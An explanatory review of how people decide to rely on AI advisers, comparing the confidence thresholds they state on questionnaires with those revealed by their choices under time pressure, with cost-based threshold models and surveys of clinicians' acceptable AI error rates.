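# How people decide when to rely on an AI adviser: the confidence they say they need and what they do under time pressure

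## The decision an operator faces when an AI gives advice

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends an action or an answer while a person makes the final decision. For example, it might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor or a deployment to a military commander. Many advisers also show a confidence score, a number or label that gives the system's estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be correct. Some psychologists and computer scientists compare the confidence people say they need before they act on a recommendation with the confidence at which they actually act, especially when they have only seconds to choose.

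A commander in a simulated naval battle has five aircraft and 30 seconds to say how many to send to defend a carrier. The AI adviser recommends three, with a confidence score of 70%. The commander can send three, some other number, or none. This example is modelled on a game that volunteers played for *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026). In that game, the battle continues while the commander thinks. The 30 seconds are the decision window, the time between receiving the advice and having to act.

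Parakh and Feigh asked participants what level of model confidence would be sufficient for them to rely on an AI's output. Participants could choose at least 50%, at least 70%, at least 90%, or 100%, or say that they would always evaluate the decision themselves. A commander who chooses "at least 90%" on this questionnaire before a battle has a stated threshold of 90%, the lowest confidence score at which they say they would rely on the advice. If that commander then sends three aircraft when the AI recommends three with a confidence score of 70%, they may have relied on advice below their stated threshold, or they may have counted the approaching enemies and decided on three without the AI's help.

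### Trust, stated threshold and reliance

Researchers have often used "trust" to mean how someone feels about an adviser, how much confidence they say they require of it, or whether its advice changed what they did. Measuring these separately can lead to different conclusions.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that shaped much of the later work, define trust, as the term is used here, as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and argue that it guides reliance without fully determining it. Other factors affect whether an intention becomes behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it. When an adviser's message is already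 on the screen, a shortage of time could well increase reliance instead, because copying the number three takes a moment while checking it may take most of the time available. Even a commander with little trust in the adviser might then follow it.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, treat trust as a latent variable, an attitude that researchers have to infer, usually from questionnaires. They distinguish it from the risks a person then takes by relying on the machine. Parakh and Feigh had participants rate their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5 after every game. A rating of 4 does not convert into a percentage, so it cannot replace a stated confidence threshold. In an earlier design paper for the same game, *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh (2025) suggested that a low confidence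 score should make people less ready to follow that suggestion but might raise their overall trust in the adviser, because the score appears to reflect the adviser's limits.

Reliance is behaviour in which the advice changes or determines the person's decision. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is how often the final decision matches the advice, but this includes decisions the person would have made anyway. The switch rate isolates the cases in which the advice changed the decision. It is how often a person who first disagreed with the advice changes their answer to match it. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions and would have chosen the adviser's answer unaided in 60 of them. If they first disagree in the other 40 and switch in 10 of those, the agreement rate is 70% and the switch rate is 25%.

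To calculate a switch rate, a researcher must know what the person thought before seeing the advice. In answer-first procedures, people give their own answer before they see the advice. In advice-first procedures, such as the naval game, they see the advice at once, so a commander who sends the recommended three aircraft might have sent three regardless. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with behavioural measures of reliance and found that 20 used an answer-first procedure and four an advice-first one, with some using both. Answer-first procedures also change the task, because people have already committed to an answer when they see the advice, whereas an operator may see the problem and the recommendation together.

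Neither rate measures unchecked acceptance, which is following advice without evaluating it independently, because someone who works through the problem and is persuaded is recorded the same way as someone who simply copies. The difference matters for the stated threshold too. Parakh and Feigh say they asked when participants would accept a suggestion without evaluating it, but the question participants saw mentioned only "relying" on the output. A person could consistently require 90% before accepting a recommendation unchecked, yet accept one at 70% after checking it and finding it sensible.

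A revealed threshold is the confidence score at which a person's recorded choices shift from mostly rejecting advice to mostly accepting it. If a commander accepts two out of ten recommendations scored 50%, four out of ten scored 60%, seven out of ten scored 70% and nine out of ten scored 90%, the revealed threshold lies between 60% and 70%. If a commander accepts nearly everything, the record shows only that any threshold lies below the lowest score displayed. In advice-first experiments, acceptance can rise with the score even among people who never look at it, because advisers tend to give their highest scores on easy problems, where people are likely to reach the same answer by themselves.

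### When following advice is a mistake

Whether reliance helps depends on whether the advice is right. The usual classification crosses the quality of the advice with the person's response.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give examples of both from older kinds of automation. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

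The table does not record what the person would have done alone, so when someone independently makes the same mistake as the adviser, it counts as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter scheme, used in ten of their 22 studies, that covers only cases in which either the person's initial answer or the advice was right, but not both. Under this scheme, a person relies well by switching to right advice after a wrong first answer, or by keeping a right first answer despite wrong advice. Rejecting bad advice also does not guarantee a good decision. If the adviser recommends three aircraft when the best number is one, a commander who sends two has avoided over-reliance but is still wrong.

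Researchers also have to decide what counts as "wrong" advice when some answers are better than others. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens, in which some recommendations were acceptable but not the best available. They counted people as over-relying on the AI when their answers matched either this second-best advice or plainly wrong advice. This broader definition includes some behaviour that may be reasonable, since a hurried person might sensibly settle for an acceptable answer.

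### What a confidence score means

Calibration is the match between an adviser's confidence scores and how often its advice is right. If 70 of 100 recommendations scored at 70% turn out to be right, the adviser is well calibrated at that score. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident, and a commander who applies a stated threshold of 70% will be acting on advice that is right only half the time. If 90 are right, the same commander could safely have set a lower threshold.

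A confidence score helps a commander tell good recommendations from bad ones only if it tends to be higher for the good ones. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. An adviser that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but it gives good and bad recommendations the same score.

The table above can record over-reliance even when a person follows the better policy. Suppose a well-calibrated adviser gives 100 recommendations, each with a confidence score of 90%, to a person who would get 75 of these cases right alone and cannot spot the adviser's errors. Accepting all 100 is better, since it yields 90 right decisions instead of 75, but the table still records the ten errors as over-reliance. Counting mistakes after the event is therefore not the same as judging whether the person's threshold was sensible.

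The scores shown in experiments are not always calibrated in this strict sense. For the naval game, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh planned to show scores between 50% and 100% and to select scenarios in which high scores went with effective actions. This puts the scores in the right order but does not ensure that actions scored at 70% succeed 70% of the time. Parakh and Feigh later computed the score as the log probability of the action selected by the adviser's decision rule. That number reflects how strongly the rule favours an action over the alternatives, not a measured chance that the action will succeed, and a badly trained system can strongly favour a bad move. In the older literature, Lee and See use "calibration" differently, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do.

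### Three ways of being short of time

Studies of "time pressure" differ in what happens to a person who takes too long. In the naval game, the commander must enter a decision before a fixed 30-second deadline.

Swaroop and colleagues showed participants a timer that carried no penalty of its own. It counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers while the participant kept working. In the answer-first condition, it restarted at 20 seconds when the advice appeared. Such a timer can make people hurry, but they can still check the advice if they want to.

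The remaining kind of pressure comes from workload, when time spent on one decision is taken from other work. A doctor with a full waiting room has no deadline for any one patient, but a delay with one keeps the others waiting. *When time is money* (1996) examined this situation with computer simulations and two experiments. People generally adapted to the cost of delay, but under that cost their expected payoff was lower when their goal was to stress accuracy than when it was to save effort. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) studied cost and time limits together in an experiment on risky choices. A higher cost per moment made people decide faster, while having less time made mistakes more likely.

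An experiment can impose more than one kind of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues put a timer on each puzzle and also gave participants a fixed block of time in which to treat as many aliens as possible, so a slow answer left less time for the other aliens. The comparison group had the same blocks but no timers, so participants in the "no time pressure" condition still had some reason to be quick.

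A time limit does not always make people feel pressed for time, according to a contribution to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that draws on *Time-pressure perception and decision making* (Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, 2015). Thirty seconds may be ample for copying a number from a screen but far too little for working it out. Ordóñez and colleagues compare three models of perceived time pressure, which use the ratio, the difference or the relative difference between the time available and the time required. A person with 30 seconds for a 20-second task and a person with 60 seconds for a 50-second task both have ten seconds to spare, so they face equal pressure under the difference model, but the first has 1.5 times the time needed and the second only 1.2 times. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, people who were told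 that their time was usually insufficient did significantly worse at a gambling game than people who were told that it was usually enough.

### From automation to AI advice

These questions are older than current AI. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model of how people's trust in decision aids develops. Work in the 1990s mostly concerned operators who supervised automated equipment, and how reliable and predictable that equipment was. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field the terms "misuse", for over-reliance, and "disuse", which roughly means under-reliance.

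Much of that research dealt with whether an operator switched a machine on or off. Experiments on AI-assisted decisions look at individual recommendations, each of which a person can accept or reject. Without these separate choices, researchers could not estimate a revealed threshold. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed date from 2023 to 2025. Their participants were nearly always novices or online crowd workers.

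### What would count as a gap

There is a gap between what people say and what they do when their stated and revealed thresholds differ for the same adviser and task. If the commander asks for 90% confidence but starts accepting advice at 65%, the gap is 25 points, and the commander relies on the adviser more readily than stated. The opposite can also happen, as when someone claims to be content with 70% but overrules most advice scored below 90%.

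Each part of that definition rules out some apparent evidence. If doctors in a survey ask for 90% confidence and students in an experiment accept advice at 70%, the comparison supports at most an inference about the gap between what people say and what they do, because the people, systems and stakes all differ. Opinions about AI in general are not thresholds for a particular adviser either. Parakh and Feigh's opening question referred to participants' prior experience with AI, and later only the group that saw confidence scores answered it about the two advisers in the game. Group averages can also hide individual gaps. If half of a group states 60% and acts at 90%, while the other half states 90% and acts at 60%, both averages are 75%, although each person's stated and actual thresholds differ by 30 points.

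Researchers can attribute a gap between the confidence people say they need and the confidence at which they act to time pressure only if they compare the same person's choices with a short decision window and a long one. A commander who asks for 90% confidence but acts at 65% when given 30 seconds might also have acted at 65% when given an hour.

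## What confidence level it makes sense to require, and how a deadline changes it

The confidence worth requiring depends on what a person would do instead of accepting the advice, which is often to check it. A deadline can make checking both more burdensome and less effective, so someone who asks for 90% confidence when there is no hurry and accepts 65% when there is isn't necessarily being inconsistent. A simple calculation shows how far a sensible threshold can fall for that reason alone.

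### A threshold for accepting advice unchecked

Suppose advice is right with probability c, and acting on wrong advice causes a loss L, in whatever unit matters to the person. Checking the advice involves a loss k, mainly of time and effort, and corrects an error with probability d.

A person who accepts without checking loses L whenever the advice is wrong, which costs (1 − c)L on average. A person who checks pays k every time, and still loses L when the advice is wrong and the check misses the error, so the average cost is k + (1 − c)(1 − d)L. Accepting unchecked is at least as good when

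(1 − c)L ≤ k + (1 − c)(1 − d)L

which simplifies to (1 − c)dL ≤ k. The left side is the average loss that a check would prevent, so checking pays only if it prevents more than it costs. Solving for c gives the threshold:

c ≥ 1 − k/(dL)

In an invented example, a wrong decision costs 100, a check costs 5, and a check catches 80% of errors. The confidence threshold is then about 94%. If a deadline raises the cost of a check to 20 and cuts the share of errors it catches to 50%, the threshold falls to 60%.

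Suppose a naval commander receives a recommendation scored 70%. With time to spare, the average loss is 30 from accepting it and 11 from checking it, so the commander should check. Under the deadline, the average loss from accepting is still 30, but the loss from checking rises to 35, so the commander should accept. A commander who says on a questionnaire that they require 94% confidence, and then accepts this recommendation in battle, may be choosing the option with the lower average loss both times.

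| Situation | Cost of an error (L) | Cost of a check (k) | Share of errors caught (d) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 100 | 5 | 80% | 94% |
| Checks catch less | 100 | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| Checks cost more | 100 | 20 | 80% | 75% |
| Both | 100 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Both, and errors cost four times as much | 400 | 20 | 50% | 90% |

The kind of time pressure therefore matters. A fixed deadline mostly lowers d if the person has nothing else to do before it expires, while a full waiting room mostly raises k. The naval game may change both because its battle is still running. A timer with no penalty changes neither, unless it flusters people and they check badly.

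The last row of the table shows that a short deadline doesn't always justify a much lower confidence threshold. In real emergencies, mistakes often do more harm, and in this example, making an error four times as harmful raises the threshold almost to its original level.

### Other things a person can do

The formula compares only two options and assumes that a check never does harm. But a hurried person may "correct" advice that was right. If the rushed check in the example also changes one in ten right recommendations to wrong ones, the threshold drops from 60% to 50%.

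A person can also ignore the adviser and work out an answer alone. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derived a threshold for this choice. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the task alone uses up λ points and gives the right answer with probability a. Someone who treats the adviser's confidence as its probability of being right, and wants the highest average number of points, should accept its answer when that confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never makes mistakes, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%.

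This threshold never rises above a, the person's own accuracy, however high the stakes. Someone who would be right 75% of the time on their own has no reason to reject advice scored 80% and work alone. They may still have reason to check the advice, because a check can combine it with their own knowledge. The threshold for accepting advice unchecked therefore approaches 100% as errors become more serious.

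When all three options are open, accepting the advice unchecked has to beat both of the others, so the higher of their two thresholds applies. In the hurried example, checking sets a threshold of 60%. If the commander could also make a quick guess that was right 65% of the time and cost 2, guessing would set a threshold of 63%, so the commander should require 63% confidence.

Checking can also be partial. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In the paper's main example, κ is 5 minutes, a found error takes 10 minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up 600 minutes later. Some checking then saves time on average whenever the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, which amounts to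 requiring just over 99% confidence to use the draft unchecked.

In this model, a deadline that only cuts checking short doesn't justify a lower threshold, because the first minute of checking is as productive as ever. The worker should check for whatever time there is and then accept the AI's answer. The threshold falls only if each minute of checking means giving up more or if errors become harder to find. So the drop from 94% to 60% is easiest to defend where a partial check is nearly useless. Half a count of the approaching enemies is of little use to the commander, whereas reading half a document may well turn up the wrong figure.

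### When a lower threshold is a mistake

The formula also gives the average extra loss from accepting advice below the threshold, which is dL multiplied by the difference between the threshold and c. In the example, accepting advice that is right 60% of the time adds no loss under the deadline, but adds 27 per decision when there is time to spare. Accepting advice that is right only 40% of the time is a mistake even under the deadline, though a smaller one. It adds 10 per decision, because the average loss is 60 from accepting and 50 from checking.

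An overconfident adviser can mislead people even when they follow their threshold exactly. If advice scored 70% is right only half the time, the expected loss under the deadline is 50 for accepting it and 45 for checking it, so a commander who applies a sensible 60% threshold will accept advice that should have been checked. Some experimental evidence suggests that scores can mislead in this way. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify blurred images with help from one of three AI classifiers. Displaying confidence reduced the odds of a right final answer by 23% among people who worked with the least accurate classifier and raised them by 14% among those who worked with the most accurate. The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so we can't tell from this experiment whether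 low accuracy or poor calibration caused the drop.

Calibration is hard for a user to verify. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule under which a worker would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors before concluding, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85%. By my calculation, the same rule would require 47 error-free drafts for the 94% threshold above.

Users will often be unsure how far to believe the scores, and believing them too much can waste more time than believing them too little. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors come to light. A worker who thinks it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses about 7 minutes. These losses assume that errors are common enough that even the trusting worker checks a little. Lijo tested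 the prediction on AI reviewers rather than people. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

People do seem to adjust their reliance on an AI to the effort of checking it and the reward for being right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often when a right answer paid more. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking comparatively easy, but not when the maze was easy. These results support the direction of the formula, but they do not show that people set the threshold correctly or adjust it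 correctly within seconds.

### How people may actually decide

Older research on automation suggests a simpler rule, which researchers usually credit to Lee and Moray (1994): people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. The experiments behind it appear in Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could use automatic or manual control. A statistical model based on their trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. Operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

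If trust and self-confidence stand for the estimated accuracy of the machine and of oneself, this rule is the threshold of Bansal and colleagues with no weight given to the time the task takes. Later work suggests that this omission matters. Across three experiments, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* found that people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence, but perceived workload mattered too. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) found that in face matching, people who thought the system more accurate than themselves gained more from its help, but the correlation was modest, at 0.23.

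Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the rule into a model of reliance over time. An operator's preference is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to automatic control when the preference rises above a threshold θ, returns to manual control when it falls below −θ, and otherwise stays in the current mode. In decision field theory, θ grows with the time available. A short deadline should therefore make operators act on smaller differences, which could make them rely on automation more or less. Gao and Lee did not test this, and held θ constant when they fitted the model to data.

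Those studies concern whether to hand over a control task. When an adviser makes a single recommendation, a person can compare its confidence score with their own confidence. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues describe earlier work in which people were more likely to adopt advice when the AI's confidence was high and their own was low. Someone who decides this way has no fixed threshold to report on a questionnaire. They might accept a 70% recommendation when they feel 60% sure of a different answer, but reject another 70% recommendation when they feel 80% sure of their own answer.

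Another possibility is that people average their own estimate with the advice. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between the advice and their first answer. A commander who first thinks of sending five aircraft, sees a recommendation of three and sends four has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In an experiment reported in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024), 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a display, saw a machine's estimate and then answered again. A simple averaging model described their behaviour best. Love and colleagues note that studies of advice typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, but a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it the other 30% has the same mean weight without ever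 averaging.

Sending an aircraft and accepting a diagnosis are all-or-nothing decisions, but averaging one's own view with the adviser's still implies a threshold for choosing between two answers. Suppose a person is 60% sure of one answer and the adviser recommends the other. If they weight both views equally, they switch once the adviser's confidence score passes 60%, just as if they had chosen the answer with the higher confidence. If they give the advice a weight of only 0.3, the score has to reach about 73%.

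Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, split the process into two stages. In the first, activation, a person decides whether to use the advice. In the second, integration, they decide how much to change their answer. Participants marked their answer and their certainty on a slider, saw advice, and answered again. Those who received advice labelled as AI moved the slider noticeably in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task. (The advice was actually based on the average answers of about 50 people.) People were more likely to respond when the advice was given with high confidence. They were less likely to respond when they were confident in their own initial answer, and this effect was more than twice as strong. Believing that the AI was better at the task affected whether people responded, but had no clear effect on how far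 they moved the slider.

Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a response as activated if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its length. This cut-off separates real movements from negligible ones and does not measure how much confidence an adviser must show before people will listen.

### What haste might do

Time pressure could affect any of these processes, probably in different directions. One is anchoring, in which people start from a number or answer they have just seen and adjust it too little. Swaroop and colleagues argue that an AI recommendation works as an anchor and that hurried people stop adjusting sooner. Lieder and colleagues (2018) treat this as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies their model to AI advice. *Pause before action* explains that, in the model, a person repeatedly considers small changes to the current estimate and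 tends to keep those that make it more plausible. A commander who starts from the recommended three aircraft and would eventually settle on five might have reached only four when time runs out.

It is less clear whether every kind of mental strain strengthens anchoring. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less, but itself found that grogginess after waking at night did not magnify the bias. It also suggests that effortful adjustment may matter most when people produce the anchor themselves, rather than receive it, as they do with an AI's recommendation.

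When people answer before seeing the advice, their own first answer becomes the anchor they adjust from. Time pressure should then keep them closer to that answer and make them less likely to switch. Stopping the adjustment early could therefore increase reliance on the advice when it comes first and reduce it when the person answers first.

A hurried person may also skip the advice because reading it takes time. Suppose a quick guess is right 65% of the time, the advice is right 70% of the time, and an error costs $100. Following the advice saves $5 on average, so guessing is better if the time needed to read and understand the advice is worth more than $5. A bare number takes almost no time to read, but a recommendation with a paragraph of explanation could easily take more time than the advice is worth.

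Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the advice. Time pressure sometimes raised reliance and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. Overall reliance is a poor guide to the cause of such changes. When hurried, someone who follows the cost-based rule in the invented example should accept more advice scored between 60% and 94% but still check anything scored lower. Someone who anchors on the advice should also agree with it more at low scores. Someone who falls back on their first answer should switch less often, even when the score is high, and the score should make no difference to someone who skips the advice. A group may well include several of these people, since many participants in pilot studies by Swaroop and colleagues reported either ignoring the AI or relying on it heavily.

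## Questionnaires: what people say they need, and how well their answers predict what they do

Few studies ask people to state a confidence threshold. Surveys more often ask how many errors a system may make or how it should compare with a human expert. Most of these surveys are of doctors, who set a high standard, but their answers are hard to translate into a threshold.

### The error rates clinicians say they would accept

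*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll of staff at a Copenhagen radiology department, taken at a morning meeting in February 2022. The department had introduced an AI system that diagnosed knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the system had misdiagnosed its first patient. Staff answered the question "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?" and the same question about radiologists and reporting radiographers. The 44 respondents, who included secretaries and administrators, accepted an average error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans.

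The AI system did not meet that standard. It made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier validation study, while human readers in a research setting had error rates of 10–14%. Someone who applied the average answers would reject an AI that was wrong 9% of the time and accept a colleague who was wrong 11% of the time, which would mean two more mistakes in every hundred reports.

These averages are sensitive to a few high answers. The standard deviation for AI was 8.8 points, larger than the average, so a few people probably gave high figures while most gave low ones. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one respondent who would have accepted errors from AI 80% of the time and may have misread the question. Including that person would raise the averages to 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for humans, and reduce the difference from 4.5 points to 3.3.

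The acceptable error rate of 6.8% in the poll applies to all of a system's cases together, while a confidence threshold applies to a single recommendation, so the poll result can't be converted into a stated threshold of about 93%. Suppose a well-calibrated adviser gives half its recommendations a confidence of 99% and the other half 87%. Its average accuracy is 93%, so someone who wants 93% accuracy overall can accept every recommendation, but someone with a stated threshold of 93% would accept only half. A researcher who confused the two measures would expect the first person to reject advice scored at 87%, and would conclude that they had contradicted their stated preference when they accepted it.

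Other surveys ask how well AI must perform compared with human experts. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) questioned 632 specialists and trainees in ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. For AI that supports diagnostic decisions, 80% wanted fewer errors than the average specialist makes, and 64% wanted the same for disease screening. Some wanted diagnostic support to be better than the best specialist in their field: 31% of dermatologists, 24% of radiologists and radiation oncologists, and 19% of ophthalmologists.

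*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked 122 Australian dermatologists similar questions. For diagnostic support, 52% wanted AI to match or beat the best dermatologist, compared with 63% of the dermatologists in the 2019 survey. Only 38% wanted this standard for melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers. Between 5% and 20% of invited clinicians responded to these two surveys, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

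A lower standard for screening makes sense, because non-specialists are less accurate on their own than dermatologists and so have more to gain from an imperfect adviser. Ophthalmologists surveyed for *Acceptance and Perception of Artificial Intelligence Usability in Eye Care (APPRAISE)* likewise expected more of AI for ophthalmologists than of AI for primary eye care providers. The German surgeons in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* were stricter about AI that supports treatment decisions than about AI for screening, perhaps because a wrong treatment does more harm.

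Requiring an AI to match the best dermatologist is harder to justify, because the question was about diagnostic support for a dermatologist, who would still examine the patient. The requirement might be reasonable for advice that nobody checks.

Some respondents may have no number in mind. According to *AI for mental health*, the clinicians in one survey treated 80% accuracy as a benchmark for trust, but they seemed to have chosen this figure by intuition rather than worked it out. About 44% had no formal training in AI, and only 27% rated exact details of a prediction's accuracy as "very important". Eighty per cent is also a round number, and a differently worded question might well have produced 75% or 90%.

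Patients can be even more demanding. In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer, because people make mistakes. Most expected technology in healthcare to make none. Two of them gave a better reason for the double standard: a faulty AI could repeat the same error across many patients, while a radiologist having a bad day would miss only a few cases. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which combined many such interview studies, also found people who thought AI should work "flawlessly", and a researcher who was suspicious of any tool that seemed very good.

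### Why a stated threshold may be wrong

People answering a questionnaire can ask for near-perfect advice without having to spend time checking it. A respondent who pictures the harm of a mistake but forgets the time that checking takes is in effect treating that time as zero, and the formula for unchecked acceptance then gives a threshold of 100%. Hypothetical questions are therefore likely to raise stated thresholds. Lenskjold and colleagues wondered whether a slightly less accurate AI might be acceptable if it relieved overworked radiologists, but they did not give staff that choice in their poll.

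Questions that force a trade-off can give different results. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* used conjoint analysis, which infers what people value from how they rank combinations of features. In written comments, several patients objected to any use of AI. But their rankings as a group depended far more on how often the decision was wrong and whether it was checked than on whether a human or an AI made it. Patients also cared little whether the checker was a human or an AI. The objectors may have been a minority, but a survey that collected only comments could easily have overstated the resistance to AI.

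People may also want to look careful, which should raise the thresholds they state. A doctor who admits they would act on 65% confidence risks sounding reckless, particularly to a researcher from their own hospital. But in a workplace where enthusiasm for AI is a sign of being up to date, wanting to make a good impression could lower stated thresholds.

People can give a recent failure too much weight. Lenskjold and colleagues were surprised at how sceptical they became after the AI misdiagnosed the first patient. Yet a system with a 13% error rate has about a one in eight chance of getting its first case wrong, so they learned very little from this mistake that they didn't already know from the validation study. People will probably state a higher threshold if they complete a questionnaire soon after an error than if they complete it after a good week.

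Errors may also affect people's stated trust in an AI more than their reliance on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, an AI made deliberate errors, and participants' reliance fell less than their trust ratings. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk affected stated trust in AI more than reliance on it. Most of the six studies did not measure reliance after an error, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

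When researchers ask about thresholds after a task, participants may have to work out what they did and why. Kohn and colleagues list people's limited ability to look into their own minds among the weaknesses of self-report. Explanations built afterwards can hide a gap between stated and revealed thresholds, or create one. Someone who copied most of the advice out of boredom might remember accepting a lot of it and conclude that 60% confidence was enough for them. Their stated and revealed thresholds would then agree, even though the confidence score played no part in their decisions. Another person might explain the same behaviour with a more respectable rule, such as following the adviser only when it was very sure, and so appear to contradict themselves.

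Coarse answer scales create smaller errors in both directions. In the naval game's questionnaire, a commander whose real threshold was 78% would have had to choose between "at least 70%" and "at least 90%", an error of 8 or 12 points. Trust scales have a similar problem. Kohn and colleagues point out that these scales give a single value, often collected only once or twice, for an attitude that changes over time and depends on the situation. A commander might want 90% confidence when a carrier is at risk and 60% when a supply boat is, and one general question can't capture both.

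Several of these biases raise the stated threshold even without a deadline. A study that compares questionnaire answers with choices made in 30 seconds could therefore find that people act on less confidence than they say they need, even if the time limit had no effect.

### How well trust ratings predict reliance

Studies that collect both self-reports and behaviour from the same people usually ask about trust, so they can't reveal a gap between the confidence people say they need and the confidence at which they act. They do test how well questionnaire answers predict behaviour.

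Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, ran one of the larger tests, with 223 dermatologists who had an average of 15 years' experience. Participants rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant. They then saw the verdict of an AI that the instructions described as 80% accurate, and could change their rating. The AI was wrong on five images. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with five statements such as "I believe in the system."

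Dermatologists who reported more trust gave the advice more weight, but their ratings explained only 5.8% of the variance in that weight, a correlation of about 0.24. If both measures followed a bell curve, then of two dermatologists picked at random, the one who reported more trust would also give the advice more weight about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Küper and colleagues report much larger shares for two other measures. They say trust explained 24.1% of the variance in how often people switched to right advice after a wrong first answer, and 21% in how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. But their test statistics give about 6% and 4%. The published figures are probably a slip, since they match the correlations before squaring (0.24 and 0.21). More trusting dermatologists tended to follow the advice more often, both when it was right and when it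 was wrong.

Even the 5.8% may overstate how well trust predicts reliance, because participants rated their trust after the task. Someone who had just ignored the AI 20 times might report little trust in it as a result. But reliance varied little in this group, so any questionnaire would have less variation to predict. The dermatologists switched in only 10% of cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 86% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

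Because of this caution, the dermatologists gained little from the advice. They were right in 64% of cases before seeing it and 65% afterwards, whereas copying the AI every time would have made them right in 79%. An answer near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, which lowered the human scores. The AI was almost two standard deviations more accurate than the average participant, close to the "best dermatologist" standard that many Australian dermatologists said they wanted, yet it barely influenced these participants. The two studies involved different people in different countries. The dermatologists in the experiment also did not learn during the task how their accuracy compared with the AI's, and one who thought they were right 90% of the time would have seen little reason to defer to an adviser that was right 80% of the time.

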